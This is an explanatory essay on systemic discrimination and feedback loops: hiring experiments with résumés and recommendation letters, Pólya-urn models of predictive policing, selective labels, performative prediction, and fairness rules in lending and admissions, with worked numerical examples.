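This becomes difficult when the earlier decision produces something more complicated than a line on a résumé. Their second field experiment examines recommendation letters and gender instead of race. They gave a large language model, a program that generates text, résumés that were identical except for a male or female name and had it write letters for jobs in science and engineering. Earlier research had found that such programs reproduce gender differences in the letters people write. One letter praised a man who "independently spearheaded projects", and another a woman who "reliably developed and maintained" software.

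The researchers recruited 296 hiring managers to rate candidates from three sets:

- men's names, with letters written for men
- women's names, with the same letters (apart from names and pronouns)
- women's names, with letters written for women

The first two sets differ only in the candidate's apparent gender, so comparing them measures direct discrimination, which was small and statistically insignificant. The last two sets differ only in the letters, and managers rated the women with women's letters about 27 per cent of a standard deviation less likely to advance. The difference in expected wages was about 43 per cent of a standard deviation. Nearly all the discrimination in the experiment was therefore systemic. The researchers also scored the letters for words about ability, leadership and similar traits, as earlier studies had done, but those scores explained almost none of the gap,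 so someone relying on them would have concluded that the letters hardly mattered.

The December 2023 version used the same three-part design to study race. It based its work histories on an audit by Pager in which 34 per cent of white applicants and 14 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants got past the first stage of an application, so two in six of the "white" résumés had entry-level experience, compared with one in six of the "Black" ones. The researchers told the 208 hiring managers about the earlier discrimination, but the managers still rated white candidates 0.46 points higher on a ten-point scale. About 0.39 points came from the difference in experience and 0.08 from the names. The 0.39 estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

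### Two employers who decide at the same moment

In all these examples one decision comes before another, even if the researchers did not have to wait for it. A defender of the strong claim could therefore say that the researchers only reconstructed a history. Another experiment in the December 2023 version removes the history too.

Bohren and colleagues asked 100 people how many tables, from 0 to 10, they would complete for pay. Two companies would each pay them according to a noisy measure of their output. One company added three points for members of group a and subtracted three for members of group b, while the other paid everyone by the same formula. Neither company knew the other's decision. Each participant chose once as a member of group a and once as a member of group b, so ability and dislike of the work were the same in both groups.

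People chose to do less when they were in group b. As a result, the neutral company paid group b 12 cents less on average, a gap of about 20 per cent, though it had no rule about groups and no record of past treatment. The company that discriminated paid group b 74 cents less, of which 60 cents was direct and 14 cents came from the lower output.

Under the payment formula, an extra table earned the same amount in either group. The participants in group b had no obvious financial reason to do less, so they may have found the arrangement discouraging. Systemic discrimination arose even though no time passed between the two companies' decisions, and a single comparison was enough to detect it.

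This refutes the strong claim in general, but it is less useful in practice. The researchers could put the same person in both groups, which nobody can do with race. They had also designed the link between the companies. Outside a laboratory, people mostly learn to expect discrimination from what has already happened to them or their families. An iterated audit also covers only the links that someone has thought to include. A researcher who never suspects that police stops affect hiring will not test for that link, and might first notice it in records that follow people for years.

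### Different causes, the same curve

Although snapshots can miss a link, a persistent gap is not sufficient evidence of structural racism, because continuing discrimination can sustain a gap just as a feedback loop can. The gap may even shrink along the same path either way. The three invented cases below all start with an earnings gap of 1.

| What keeps the gap open | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 10 | Period 20, if all discrimination ends after period 10 |
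|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 of the gap survives each period, and employers' discrimination adds 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| No discrimination. 0.9 of the gap survives, and it exchanges 0.1 each way with a wealth gap that starts at 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 of the gap survives, and differences in upbringing or behaviour add 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

In each case, the gap after t periods is exactly 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^t. The middle row is a loop of the kind McMillon modelled, set precisely at the point where gaps last for ever. A researcher who had only perfect earnings data for the first ten periods could not tell which case she was looking at, and more years of the same data would not help.

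Changing one of the causes would help tell the three cases apart. If all discrimination stops after period 10, the gap nearly disappears in the first case and stays above 0.5 in the other two. Separating those two would require cutting the link between earnings and wealth. The earnings gap would fall to about 0.19 by period 20 if the loop had sustained it, and would stay at 0.51 if upbringing or behaviour had.

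In practice, the causes also overlap. Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020), in *Race Discrimination*, conclude that there is substantial evidence of discrimination but that economists know little about how much of the racial disparities it explains. They also argue that disparities and discrimination reinforce each other, so the top two rows of the table may both describe the same labour market.

### Bias or development

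The bottom row of the table is close to the view of Glenn Loury, the economist whose taxi example McMillon borrowed. In a June 2021 talk, *The Bias Narrative versus the Development Narrative*, Loury observes that several accounts can fit the same facts about racial inequality. The bias narrative attributes disparities mainly to how others treat Black Americans. The development narrative, which he prefers, gives more weight to patterns of behaviour in some Black communities that keep people from developing their abilities, and to the families, schools and peer groups in which those patterns form.

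Loury's example is school discipline. American schools suspend Black pupils at a higher rate than white pupils. Staff may punish the same act more harshly when a Black pupil commits it, and in that case the authorities should intervene. But disruptive behaviour may also be more common among Black pupils for reasons that lie outside the school. Loury says that suing the school district would then be a terrible mistake, and that it would be better to improve the experiences that shape the pupils' behaviour.

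Loury also complains that people who speak of "systemic racism" rarely say which structures and processes they mean. The complaint is fair, and following outcomes over time does not answer it. Ten more years of suspension rates would not show which of his two explanations was right. A study at a single point in time would be more useful, such as one in which teachers judged written accounts of the same incident with different pupils' names. Loury's talk has a similar gap, because he mentions single parenthood, time spent on homework and the values of peer groups without estimating how much of any disparity they explain.

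Defenders of the structural account can reply that the conditions in which people develop are part of the structure. Even if teachers judged every incident evenly, Black pupils might still be in trouble more often because segregation had put them in poorer neighbourhoods and worse schools. Loury largely accepts this. He says that the behaviour may well be "a consequence of structural conditions and historical dynamics", and he takes seriously the sociologist Orlando Patterson's view that slavery damaged Black family life in ways that still matter. He also argues that people develop their abilities through social networks, and that racial disparities will persist while those networks remain racially separate. His work with Bowles and Sethi describes the same mechanism.

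Much of the dispute therefore depends on the choice of reference qualification. Someone who compares pupils with the same behaviour will leave out the development side, while someone who compares children with the same prospects at birth will include it and call it technological systemic discrimination to the extent that discriminatory decisions caused it. Bohren and colleagues say it is still debated whether differences in people's preferences should count at all.

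The remaining disagreement is moral, so no study of outcomes, however long, could settle it. Loury thinks that explaining violence or school failure entirely by history treats Black people as puppets and denies them responsibility for their own lives. His critics can answer that a person may be responsible for a choice while others are responsible for how few choices that person had.

### What a record over time adds

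A long record is most useful when something changes for a known reason. Bohren and colleagues give the example of quotas. If a gap exists because decision-makers are prejudiced, or judge people by their group's average, a quota should close it only while the quota lasts. If the gap exists because one group has had fewer chances to develop a skill, a quota may produce a lasting improvement by giving people a reason to invest in that skill. They cite De Sousa and Niederle's study of French team chess, where a new rule required a minimum number of female players. Women's play improved in France but not in other countries, presumably because clubs now had a reason to train women.

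Data from a single point in time could not have shown this, because the evidence depends on the order of events and on the comparison with countries that had no such rule. Data collected over time can also show how quickly a gap fades and whether a disparity in one institution tends to appear before a disparity in another.

A gap that reopens after a quota ends is harder to interpret than one that stays closed. Decision-makers may have gone back to discriminating, or the gap may have reopened without any discrimination because another gap still contributes to it, as in McMillon's model. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to test whether people with the same file now receive the same treatment.

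## How can a system's own outputs make it misjudge two equal neighbourhoods?

Officers on patrol discover crimes only in the places they visit, so a police force that sends patrols where it has already recorded crime will keep recording more crime there. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but one starts with more records, the difference in records can last for as long as the force assigns patrols this way. Nobody has to enter a false record or dislike the residents for this to happen. If past policing concentrated on Black neighbourhoods, the rule produces a racial disparity in patrols even though it uses only counts of incidents.

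### Where an output can re-enter a system

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops in them by the part of the system that a decision affects. They distinguish five types:

- In a sampling loop, a decision affects who comes to the system at all. People with foreign accents may stop using a speech-recognition product that understands them badly, which leaves mostly native speakers' voices to train it on.
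- In an individual loop, the decision changes the people themselves, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' opinions.
- In a feature loop, it changes what the system can observe about a person. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a higher credit score.
- In an outcome loop, it changes the outcome before anyone records it. A lender may charge a risky applicant more interest, which makes default more likely.
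- In a model loop, it determines which examples enter the data for retraining. An employer learns how well applicants work only if it hires them.

Refusing all first-time borrowers left the invented lender without repayment records for them, which is a model loop, and left the applicants without credit histories, which is a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues note that lending can contain all five types of feedback loop.

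They also found that a loop can reduce an error as well as preserve it. In one simulation, a platform recommended a video to 1,000 users in two groups, and at first underestimated how much one group would like it. A feature loop removed this error because the users' clicks supplied better information about their interests. In a simulation with a model loop, the platform learned whether a user was interested only after recommending the video to that user. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that got most of the recommendations. Its predictions for the other group stayed poor much longer, and improved only because one of that group's members occasionally got a recommendation by chance.

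A model loop can produce errors even if its decisions don't change anybody's behaviour, because the errors come entirely from what the system can observe.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Computer scientists call selective observation the "selective labels" problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime, but a risk-assessment program has to predict those outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school admissions, hiring and health care among other settings with the same problem.

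The simplest response is to use only the cases with a known outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this can hide a disparity. One common test of fairness asks whether people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one in each group. A lender that runs this test only on the people it accepted will pass even if it refused nearly everyone in one group who would have repaid, because everyone in the data got a loan.

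### An urn full of crime records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what selective observation does to a police force. They used a Pólya urn, the device with which Roithmayr illustrated the effect of early luck. Their force has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each past incident record, red for area A and black for area B. Every day goes as follows:

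1. Someone draws a ball at random, and its colour decides which area the officer patrols. The ball then goes back into the urn.
2. The officer either discovers a crime or doesn't. The chance of a discovery is the crime rate of that area.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The proportion of red balls is both the force's estimate of area A's share of all crime and the chance that the officer goes there the next day. Adding a ball is a very simple kind of retraining.

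Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and a patrol in either area discovers a crime one day in ten. Over 1,000 days, the officer will go to area A about 600 times and discover about 60 crimes, and to area B about 400 times and discover about 40. The urn will then hold about 120 red balls and 80 black ones, which is still 60 per cent red. New records arrive in the same proportion as the old ones, whatever that proportion is, so nothing pulls the red share back to the correct 50 per cent. In McMillon's model of racial gaps, this corresponds to the threshold at which a gap neither fades nor grows.

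Chance still moves the share around, especially early on. As the urn fills up, each new ball makes less difference, and the share settles. Ensign and colleagues give the probabilities of the levels at which it can settle:

long-run share of patrols in area A ~ Beta(n_A, n_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The beta distribution describes a random number between 0 and 1. Its average is n_A / (n_A + n_B), the starting share of red balls, and it gets narrower as the two numbers grow. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely. With 6 red balls and 4 black ones, the average is 60 per cent, but there is about one chance in four that most patrols will end up in area B.

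Ensign and colleagues took starting counts for their simulations from Oakland, California, where the two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. They did not calculate what would happen if those areas had equal crime, but their formula implies that the first area's share would settle at an average of 609/988, or about 62 per cent. The standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, so the share would end up within about three points of that average in roughly 19 cases out of 20. It would have practically no chance of reaching the correct share, 50 per cent. A long history of recorded incidents reduces the variation in the outcome without bringing it closer to the correct share.

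Every record in this urn can be true. The error lies in treating the number of records as a measure of crime without considering how often anyone looked. If the officer chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day, Ensign and colleagues note, the records would come to show equal crime. (Dividing the discoveries by the number of patrols would also reveal it, which gives an auditor a way to expose the error.)

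In *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007), the mathematician Robin Pemantle describes the same behaviour in a general setting and remarks that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it and given it different names. Economists mostly call it "lock-in", as Roithmayr does.

A district's share of patrols stays near its starting level only if the force sends out patrols in exact proportion to its records. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), simulates two districts with equal crime, one starting with 20 per cent of the patrols and the other with 80 per cent. Under proportional allocation, the split stayed at 20 to 80. When naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, made the predictions, the district that started with 80 per cent had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Even when the districts started with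 equal patrols, naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one of them, and each district received them all in five of ten runs. FRA explains that such models can react to random variation in the data and amplify small differences. If a district has 55 per cent of the records and the model turns this into 60 per cent of the patrols, the next batch of records will be more lopsided than the last.

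### A one-point difference in crime

Ensign and colleagues next let the crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, area B ought to get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent, but under the urn's rule it eventually gets all of them.

At first, patrols are divided equally and 52.4 per cent of the new records come from area B, which is the correct share. As those records accumulate, area B's share of the patrols rises towards 52.4 per cent. Once it reaches that level, 54.8 per cent of the new records come from area B, because it has more patrols and each patrol records more crime there. The system is now counting the difference in crime twice, so area B's share of the patrols keeps rising past the correct value.

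The proof relies on a theorem in Renlund's *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010). The theorem also shows that the starting balls affect the long-run share only if both areas add balls at the same rate and drawing one colour never adds balls of the other. In every other case, the share approaches a single value that does not depend on the urn's history.

No two neighbourhoods have precisely equal crime, but biased records from the past can still matter because the eventual outcome can take a very long time to arrive. Janson (2024), in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns*, gives the speed at which each colour grows. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the number of records in area B grows in proportion to the number of days, n, and the number in area A in proportion to n^(10/11). The ratio of B's records to A's therefore doubles only when the number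 of days grows about 2,000-fold.

Suppose the area with a crime rate of 10 per cent starts with Oakland's 609 records, and the area with 11 per cent starts with 379. According to the theorem, the second area will end up with every patrol. A rough calculation based on these growth rates suggests that, with one patrol a day, the second area would take several thousand years even to draw level. Until then, the area with less crime would get most of the patrols because it started with more records.

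The change is much faster if the force discards old records, because the urn stays small and each new ball counts for more. PredPol, a commercial program for predicting where crime will happen, bases its forecasts on a limited period of recent data. If the two areas have equal crime, discarding records also means that the share keeps drifting by chance instead of settling near 62 per cent. Once the last ball of one colour has gone, the officer never again visits the area that colour represents, and so cannot discover any crime there.

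### Adding residents' reports

So far, every new record in the model has come from a patrol. Police forces also hear about crime from victims and witnesses, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports from both areas to the urn every day. They give reports a weight of w and patrol discoveries a weight of 1 − w, and assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate.

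If the two areas have equal crime, reports solve the problem in the long run because they add the same number of balls of each colour, which pulls the share towards one half. Pemantle discusses an urn of this kind, named after Bernard Friedman, in which every draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and fewer of the other. The share goes to one half even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

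This takes longer when reports have less weight. In the Oakland example, the first area starts about 12 percentage points above its correct share. If reports and discoveries count equally, the excess falls to about 3 points once the urn holds eight times as many records as at the start. If reports have a weight of 0.1, the same fall requires about 2,000 times the starting number of records.

When crime rates differ, reports reduce the error without removing it. With a and b for the crime rates in areas A and B, the long-run share x of patrols in area A is the solution between 0 and 1 of

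(1 − w)(b − a)x² − [(1 − w)(b − a) + w(a + b)]x + wa = 0

when reports have some weight. For rates of 10 and 11 per cent, this equation gives the following results:

| Weight of residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in area B |
|---|---|
| 0 (patrol discoveries only) | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 (reports only) | 52%, the correct share |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the error disappears only if the force ignores its own discoveries or the areas have the same crime rate, and that predicting crime is useful precisely when the areas differ. The table supports them, but it also shows that giving accurate reports moderate weight removes most of the error in this example. The size of the error therefore depends largely on the kind of crime, because victims usually report a stolen car, whereas the police mostly learn of drug possession by searching people.

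*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about ResourceRouter, a program that directs patrols. Two of the five authors work for SoundThinking, which sells the program. They say it relies on types of crime that victims and other citizens report in most cases. If those reports are accurate, the program should be near the bottom of the table.

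They also question whether Ensign and colleagues' remedy applies to modern systems, which use information that patrols do not produce, such as the weather, the season and the location of liquor stores. But the source of the recorded outcomes matters most for a model loop. These systems still have to learn how the weather or a liquor store relates to crime, and if they learn this from patrol discoveries, they will treat the places where officers have looked as the places where crime happens.

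### Discarding records to correct the count

The urn gives wrong results because area A's new records depend on its crime rate multiplied by its share of the patrols, while the force wants to know the crime rate alone. Ensign and colleagues fix this by drawing a second ball after the officer discovers a crime, and adding the record to the urn only if that ball's colour differs from the first's.

Suppose 90 per cent of the balls are red. The officer goes to area A on 90 per cent of days, and the force keeps 10 per cent of the records from there. The officer goes to area B on 10 per cent of days, and the force keeps 90 per cent of those records. The rates at which the urn gains balls are then

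- area A: 0.9 × 0.1 × crime rate in A
- area B: 0.1 × 0.9 × crime rate in B

The first two numbers multiply to the same value in both lines, so the force adds new balls in proportion to the crime rates, however it divides the patrols. In time, these outnumber the misleading balls that were in the urn at the start. If residents' reports also go into the urn, the force must apply the second draw only to patrol discoveries and give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

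If crime is equal and patrols are split 90 to 10, the method discards 82 per cent of the force's discoveries. If the split is 99 to 1, it discards 98 per cent, so the correction is slowest where the imbalance is worst.

A force could keep all its records instead of discarding some, and weight each one by the inverse of the chance that its area is patrolled. A record from an area that gets 90 per cent of the patrols would count as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 records, and one from an area that gets 10 per cent would count as 10. Survey statisticians use this method, called inverse-probability weighting, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Ensign and colleagues describe their second draw as a version of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a weighting method from 1952.

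Weighting uses all the data, but the estimates can become very unstable. If an area gets one patrol in a hundred, a single discovery there counts as 100 records, so chance results on one day can greatly change the estimate. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling data from all the decision rules that a system has used.

Neither method works if the chance of looking is zero. The urn always leaves some chance of visiting an area with at least one ball, but the invented lender refused every applicant above its cutoff, so it had no new records of first-time borrowers to weight. Such a lender needs exploration, which means making some decisions at random, or against the model's ranking, to learn outcomes it would otherwise never see. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work that found decision rules need such randomness to avoid making bias worse, and they designed their own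 algorithm to encourage exploration.

A lender could also use a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in each group's estimated repayment rate then equals the share of applicants refused multiplied by the average error of the predictions about them. Suppose two groups are equally likely to repay, and the model's predicted repayment rate for refused applicants is 10 percentage points too low in both. If the lender refuses 60 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, its estimates will be 6 points too low for the first group and 2 points too low for the second. The lender will see a 4-point gap between two equal groups, even though the predictions are equally wrong for both.

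### The Oakland runs

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with data from an earlier study of Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which combined police records with estimates of drug use based on health surveys. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents to the area with the second most, and to an area chosen at random. They treated the estimated number of drug-use incidents per day as the true crime rate.

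| Area | Past records | Estimated incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

Each comparison was run 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days, and each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols in the first comparison and 61 per cent in the second. In both comparisons, when only patrol discoveries counted, the urn model converged on sending all patrols to the top area.

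When reports and discoveries counted equally, the error was smaller, but the shares still settled at the wrong level. The equation above gives about 60 and 66 per cent. With the correction, the shares appeared to converge to the right values, with and without residents' reports.

The second comparison is weaker evidence of runaway feedback than it seems. The top area had only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use as the randomly chosen one but 87 times as many records, so it started with 99 per cent of the balls and the loop could add very little. The records were already skewed, and the loop prevented new data from correcting them.

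In the first comparison, the loop had the larger effect, moving the share from 62 to 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues write that they found similar results when the balls did not disappear. But a rough calculation with the same rates suggests that the top area's share would then have been only about 70 per cent after 1,000 days. Discarding old records does not change the direction of the error, but it seems to make the error grow much faster.

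They then replaced the urn with a version of PredPol, trained each day on the previous 180 days of data, and simulated a year 300 times. Its predicted shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values. The researchers then filtered the program's input, keeping each record of discovered crime with a probability equal to the predicted crime share of the area that police had not visited that day. With the filter, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares but were still noisy. A police force could apply this filter without knowing how the program works, which is useful when a company keeps its software secret.

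### What the urn takes for granted

The model's definition of a correct answer is an assumption. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime. They defend this with the example of a force that has exactly enough officers to stop all crime, so that any other division would waste some of them. Someone else might want patrols in proportion to population, or fewer patrols where they do more harm than good. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime and equal populations, dividing patrols by either crime or population gives each neighbourhood 50 per cent.

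The urn model also omits much of real policing. In the model, police cover only two areas and record only that a crime happened, and their patrols neither deter crime nor change how residents behave.

The correction's most important assumption is that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption crucial and accept that their correction might fail without it. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers stop and search people more often in area A, so that a patrol has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a crime there and a 10 per cent chance in area B. The uncorrected urn would eventually send every patrol to area A. The corrected urn would send two-thirds of them there, because it removes the effect of how often officers visit an area but still allocates patrols by the rate at which they discover crime, which is higher where they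 stop and search more people.

The difference can arise without prejudice. FRA points out that police can see drug dealing or violence in the street more easily than fraud or tax evasion. In its simulations without residents' reports, all the patrols could end up in the district with less crime if the crime there was easier to see.

Residents' reports can also be misleading. When FRA simulated nearly equal crime in the two districts but made reporting more than twice as common in one, the district with slightly less crime could end up with most of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues' correction does not fix this error because it does not adjust the reports.

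Reports also depend on how the police have behaved in the past. In an FRA survey, 25 per cent of people who had not reported a burglary said they expected the police to do nothing, and 7 per cent said they did not trust the police in general. People who believed that officers had stopped them because of their ethnicity trusted the police less. Residents of a neighbourhood with a history of such stops may therefore report a smaller share of burglaries, and the police could patrol the area too heavily for drugs while underestimating how often its residents are victims of crime.

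## What happens when decisions change the people who are judged?

A decision system can predict everyone's outcome correctly and still keep a racial disparity going if its decisions affect what people can do later. In the urn model, the police misjudged two equal neighbourhoods because they saw only part of the crime, so better information would correct the mistake. But better information does not help if a refused loan leaves a family poorer and the next model correctly rates that family as a worse risk.

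### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. In the outcome loop, for example, a lender charges more interest to a borrower it predicts is likely to default, and the extra interest makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the numbers in the model and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using the model. Retraining on D(θ) may give a different model, which produces a new distribution. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

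In an invented example, 6 per cent of a group would default if the bank charged no extra interest, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the actual rate:

default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted rate

If a bank initially predicts that 6 per cent of borrowers will default, 8.4 per cent do. It retrains its model and predicts 8.4 per cent, and 9.4 per cent default. With further retraining, the rate approaches 10 per cent, where prediction and outcome agree. A bank that starts by predicting 20 per cent will also end up at 10 per cent.

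Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the distribution can change when the model changes. The symbols γ and β describe the loss, the penalty for errors that training minimises. A high γ means the loss rises steeply around the best model, so the data determine that model precisely. A high β means the slope of the loss can change quickly when the model or the data change. Roughly, retraining settles if people react weakly enough to the model. With squared error as the loss, the invented example has ε = 0.4 and γ/β = 1.

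If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, everyone's outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0 forever.

When the condition holds, two groups that react in the same way will end up with the same predicted risk, no matter how badly the bank misjudged one of them at first. This assumes that the distribution depends only on the model now in use, so the framework can't account for a family that is still in debt because of an earlier model's interest rates.

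### Stable but unequal

Suppose a second group has smaller savings, so each point of predicted risk adds 0.6 points to its default rate instead of 0.4. Its rate settles at 15 per cent, 5 points above the first group's, although both groups would default at 6 per cent without the extra interest. The model predicts both rates correctly, so retraining it does not change them.

A stable model isn't necessarily good for the organisation either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for a stable model find the model with the highest loss on the data it produces.

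*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the framework in which the population also depends on its own previous state. It gives two small examples of unequal stable points. In one, 70 per cent of a service's users belong to group a and 30 per cent to group b, and people leave if the model predicts badly for their group. The model fits the majority better, so members of group b leave. Retraining on the remaining users makes the model fit group b even worse, and it becomes stable only when group b has gone.

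In the other example, half of each group is qualified, and applicants can make themselves appear more qualified. Group a can do this much more easily than group b. The model's cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625 to offset group a's improvements, and the model is then right about everyone in group a but only 88 per cent of group b. It refuses nearly a quarter of the qualified people in group b and makes no other mistakes. Retraining does not lower the cutoff, because a lower cutoff would cause more errors in group a, which is larger.

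An organisation could add a penalty for unequal treatment each time it retrains its model. Jin and colleagues show that some common penalties can keep repeated retraining from settling on a stable model, and they propose others that avoid this problem.

### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined how fairness rules for lending affect borrowers' later credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points, one who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. If p is the probability of repayment, a loan changes the expected score by

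75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the probability of repayment, p, is above two-thirds. The expected score rises by 30 points for a borrower who is 80 per cent likely to repay and falls by 15 points for one who is 60 per cent likely to repay.

Banks are usually more cautious than this. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank profits only from lending to applicants who are more than 80 per cent likely to repay. Applicants with a 67 to 80 per cent chance of repaying would benefit, on average, from loans the bank does not want to make. A fairness rule can help a group if it leads the bank to lend to these people, but it can harm the group if the bank also lends to many people below 67 per cent.

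The following invented groups show how this works:

| Probability of repayment | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 80% |
| 75% | 20% | none |
| 60% | 20% | none |
| 40% | 40% | 20% |

Without outside constraints, the bank lends to 20 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. The average score rises by 10.5 points in group A and by 42 points in group B, so the gap widens by 31.5 points even though the bank estimated every probability correctly.

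Now suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity, the requirement that both groups receive loans at the same rate. It will choose the most profitable common rate, which depends on how many of the applicants belong to group A:

| Group A's share of all applicants | Loan rate for both groups | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | 20% | +10.5 |
| One-third to two-thirds | 40% | +14.25 |
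| One-fifth to one-third | 60% | +11.25 |
| Less than one-fifth | 80% | −0.75 |

If group A is large, the rule doesn't help it, because the bank complies by refusing most of group B. If group A is small, the bank approves its members for loans as often as group B's and accepts the extra defaults, which lower group A's average score. The rule helps group A when its size is between these extremes.

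Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm using 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, with the Black share of the population set at 18 per cent. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times the profit, because the bank was then more cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity, which requires equal loan rates only among people who would repay, did not lower the Black average in either case. However, Liu and colleagues also prove that in some other populations equal opportunity leads to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than no rule at all.

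These results assume that the bank knows how likely people are to repay. If it underestimates how likely one group is to repay, as the invented lender did with first-time borrowers, it starts by lending that group too little. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules then help in a wider range of cases.

The scores and repayment records in this simulation are real, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that the analysis requires an exact formula for how a decision affects people later, and proposes a method that works without one. Liu and colleagues also follow the effects of a decision for only one step, because they expect changes in the economy to matter more over longer periods.

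### A classifier that never makes a mistake

In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) studied the loop's long-run outcome. In their main example, 100 members of a protected group and 200 other people compete for 50 places. The example assumes that the 50 people with the highest scores are the ones who would succeed, and the classifier picks exactly those 50. It makes no errors, applies the same cutoff to everyone and never uses group membership, so it passes nearly every common test of fairness except demographic parity.

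After each round, a group's average score μ changes according to

μ(t+1) = (1 − α) · μ(t) + β · (share of the group accepted in round t)

In the model by Paaßen and colleagues, people lose a fraction α of their score each round, and each acceptance raises the average score of the accepted person's whole group by an amount that depends on β. They set α at 0.5 and β at 5.

Suppose the protected group starts with an average of 1.6 and the others with 1.7. The classifier accepts 15.5 per cent of the protected group and 17.3 per cent of the others. After two rounds the averages are about 1.54 and 1.73. The gap keeps growing until the protected group's average reaches zero and the others, with an average of 2.5, get all 50 places. This outcome is stable, so a small improvement in the protected group's scores would fade.

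Demographic parity gives places to one-sixth of each group. The gap between the groups' average scores then halves every round, and both averages approach 1.67. Once the averages are equal, selecting the top sixth of each group also selects the top sixth of the whole population, so parity no longer requires any errors. Parity doesn't lower the population's long-run average score either, since 100 people at zero and 200 at 2.5 also average 1.67.

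The gap grows because places are scarce. When the cutoff is high, a small difference between two averages makes a large difference to how many people in each group reach it. The equations imply that, near equality, a small gap is multiplied each round by

1 − α + α · ln(1/P)

where P is the share of the population that gets a place. This is above 1 only if P is below about 37 per cent. With places for half the population, a small gap would shrink without any fairness rule.

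Paaßen and colleagues say that their model is not necessarily realistic and shows only that such situations can exist. In the model, a group that falls behind cannot recover through schools or work that the classifier does not control. Roithmayr and Robinson's simulation of neighbourhoods has a similar limitation, because its families earn no wages.

### When an advantage spreads through a group

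In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) reach a different result with another error-free selection process. Their model has two identical groups, and each person is either a high type or a low type. A college admits high types first and gives any remaining places to low types. Admitted people become or remain high types with probability 0.9, regardless of group. High types who are not admitted stay high with a lower probability, and low types who are not admitted stay low.

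Gaps still arise by chance, especially in small populations. If there are college places for a tenth of the population and each group has about ten members, one group can at some point contain nearly all the high types. But these gaps fade. If there are places for 30 per cent of people, a small gap shrinks by an average of about 14 per cent each generation. Gaps last longer if college is more effective, because the group with more graduates then keeps its lead more easily.

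The researchers then gave a small advantage to people who did not get into college but belonged to the group with more high types. An extra 3 percentage points in the probability of being a high type was enough to make the gap permanent. With an extra 15 points or more, the other group eventually had no high types and no college places. Even if the groups became equal, chance would separate them again, and the advantage would then make the new gap permanent.

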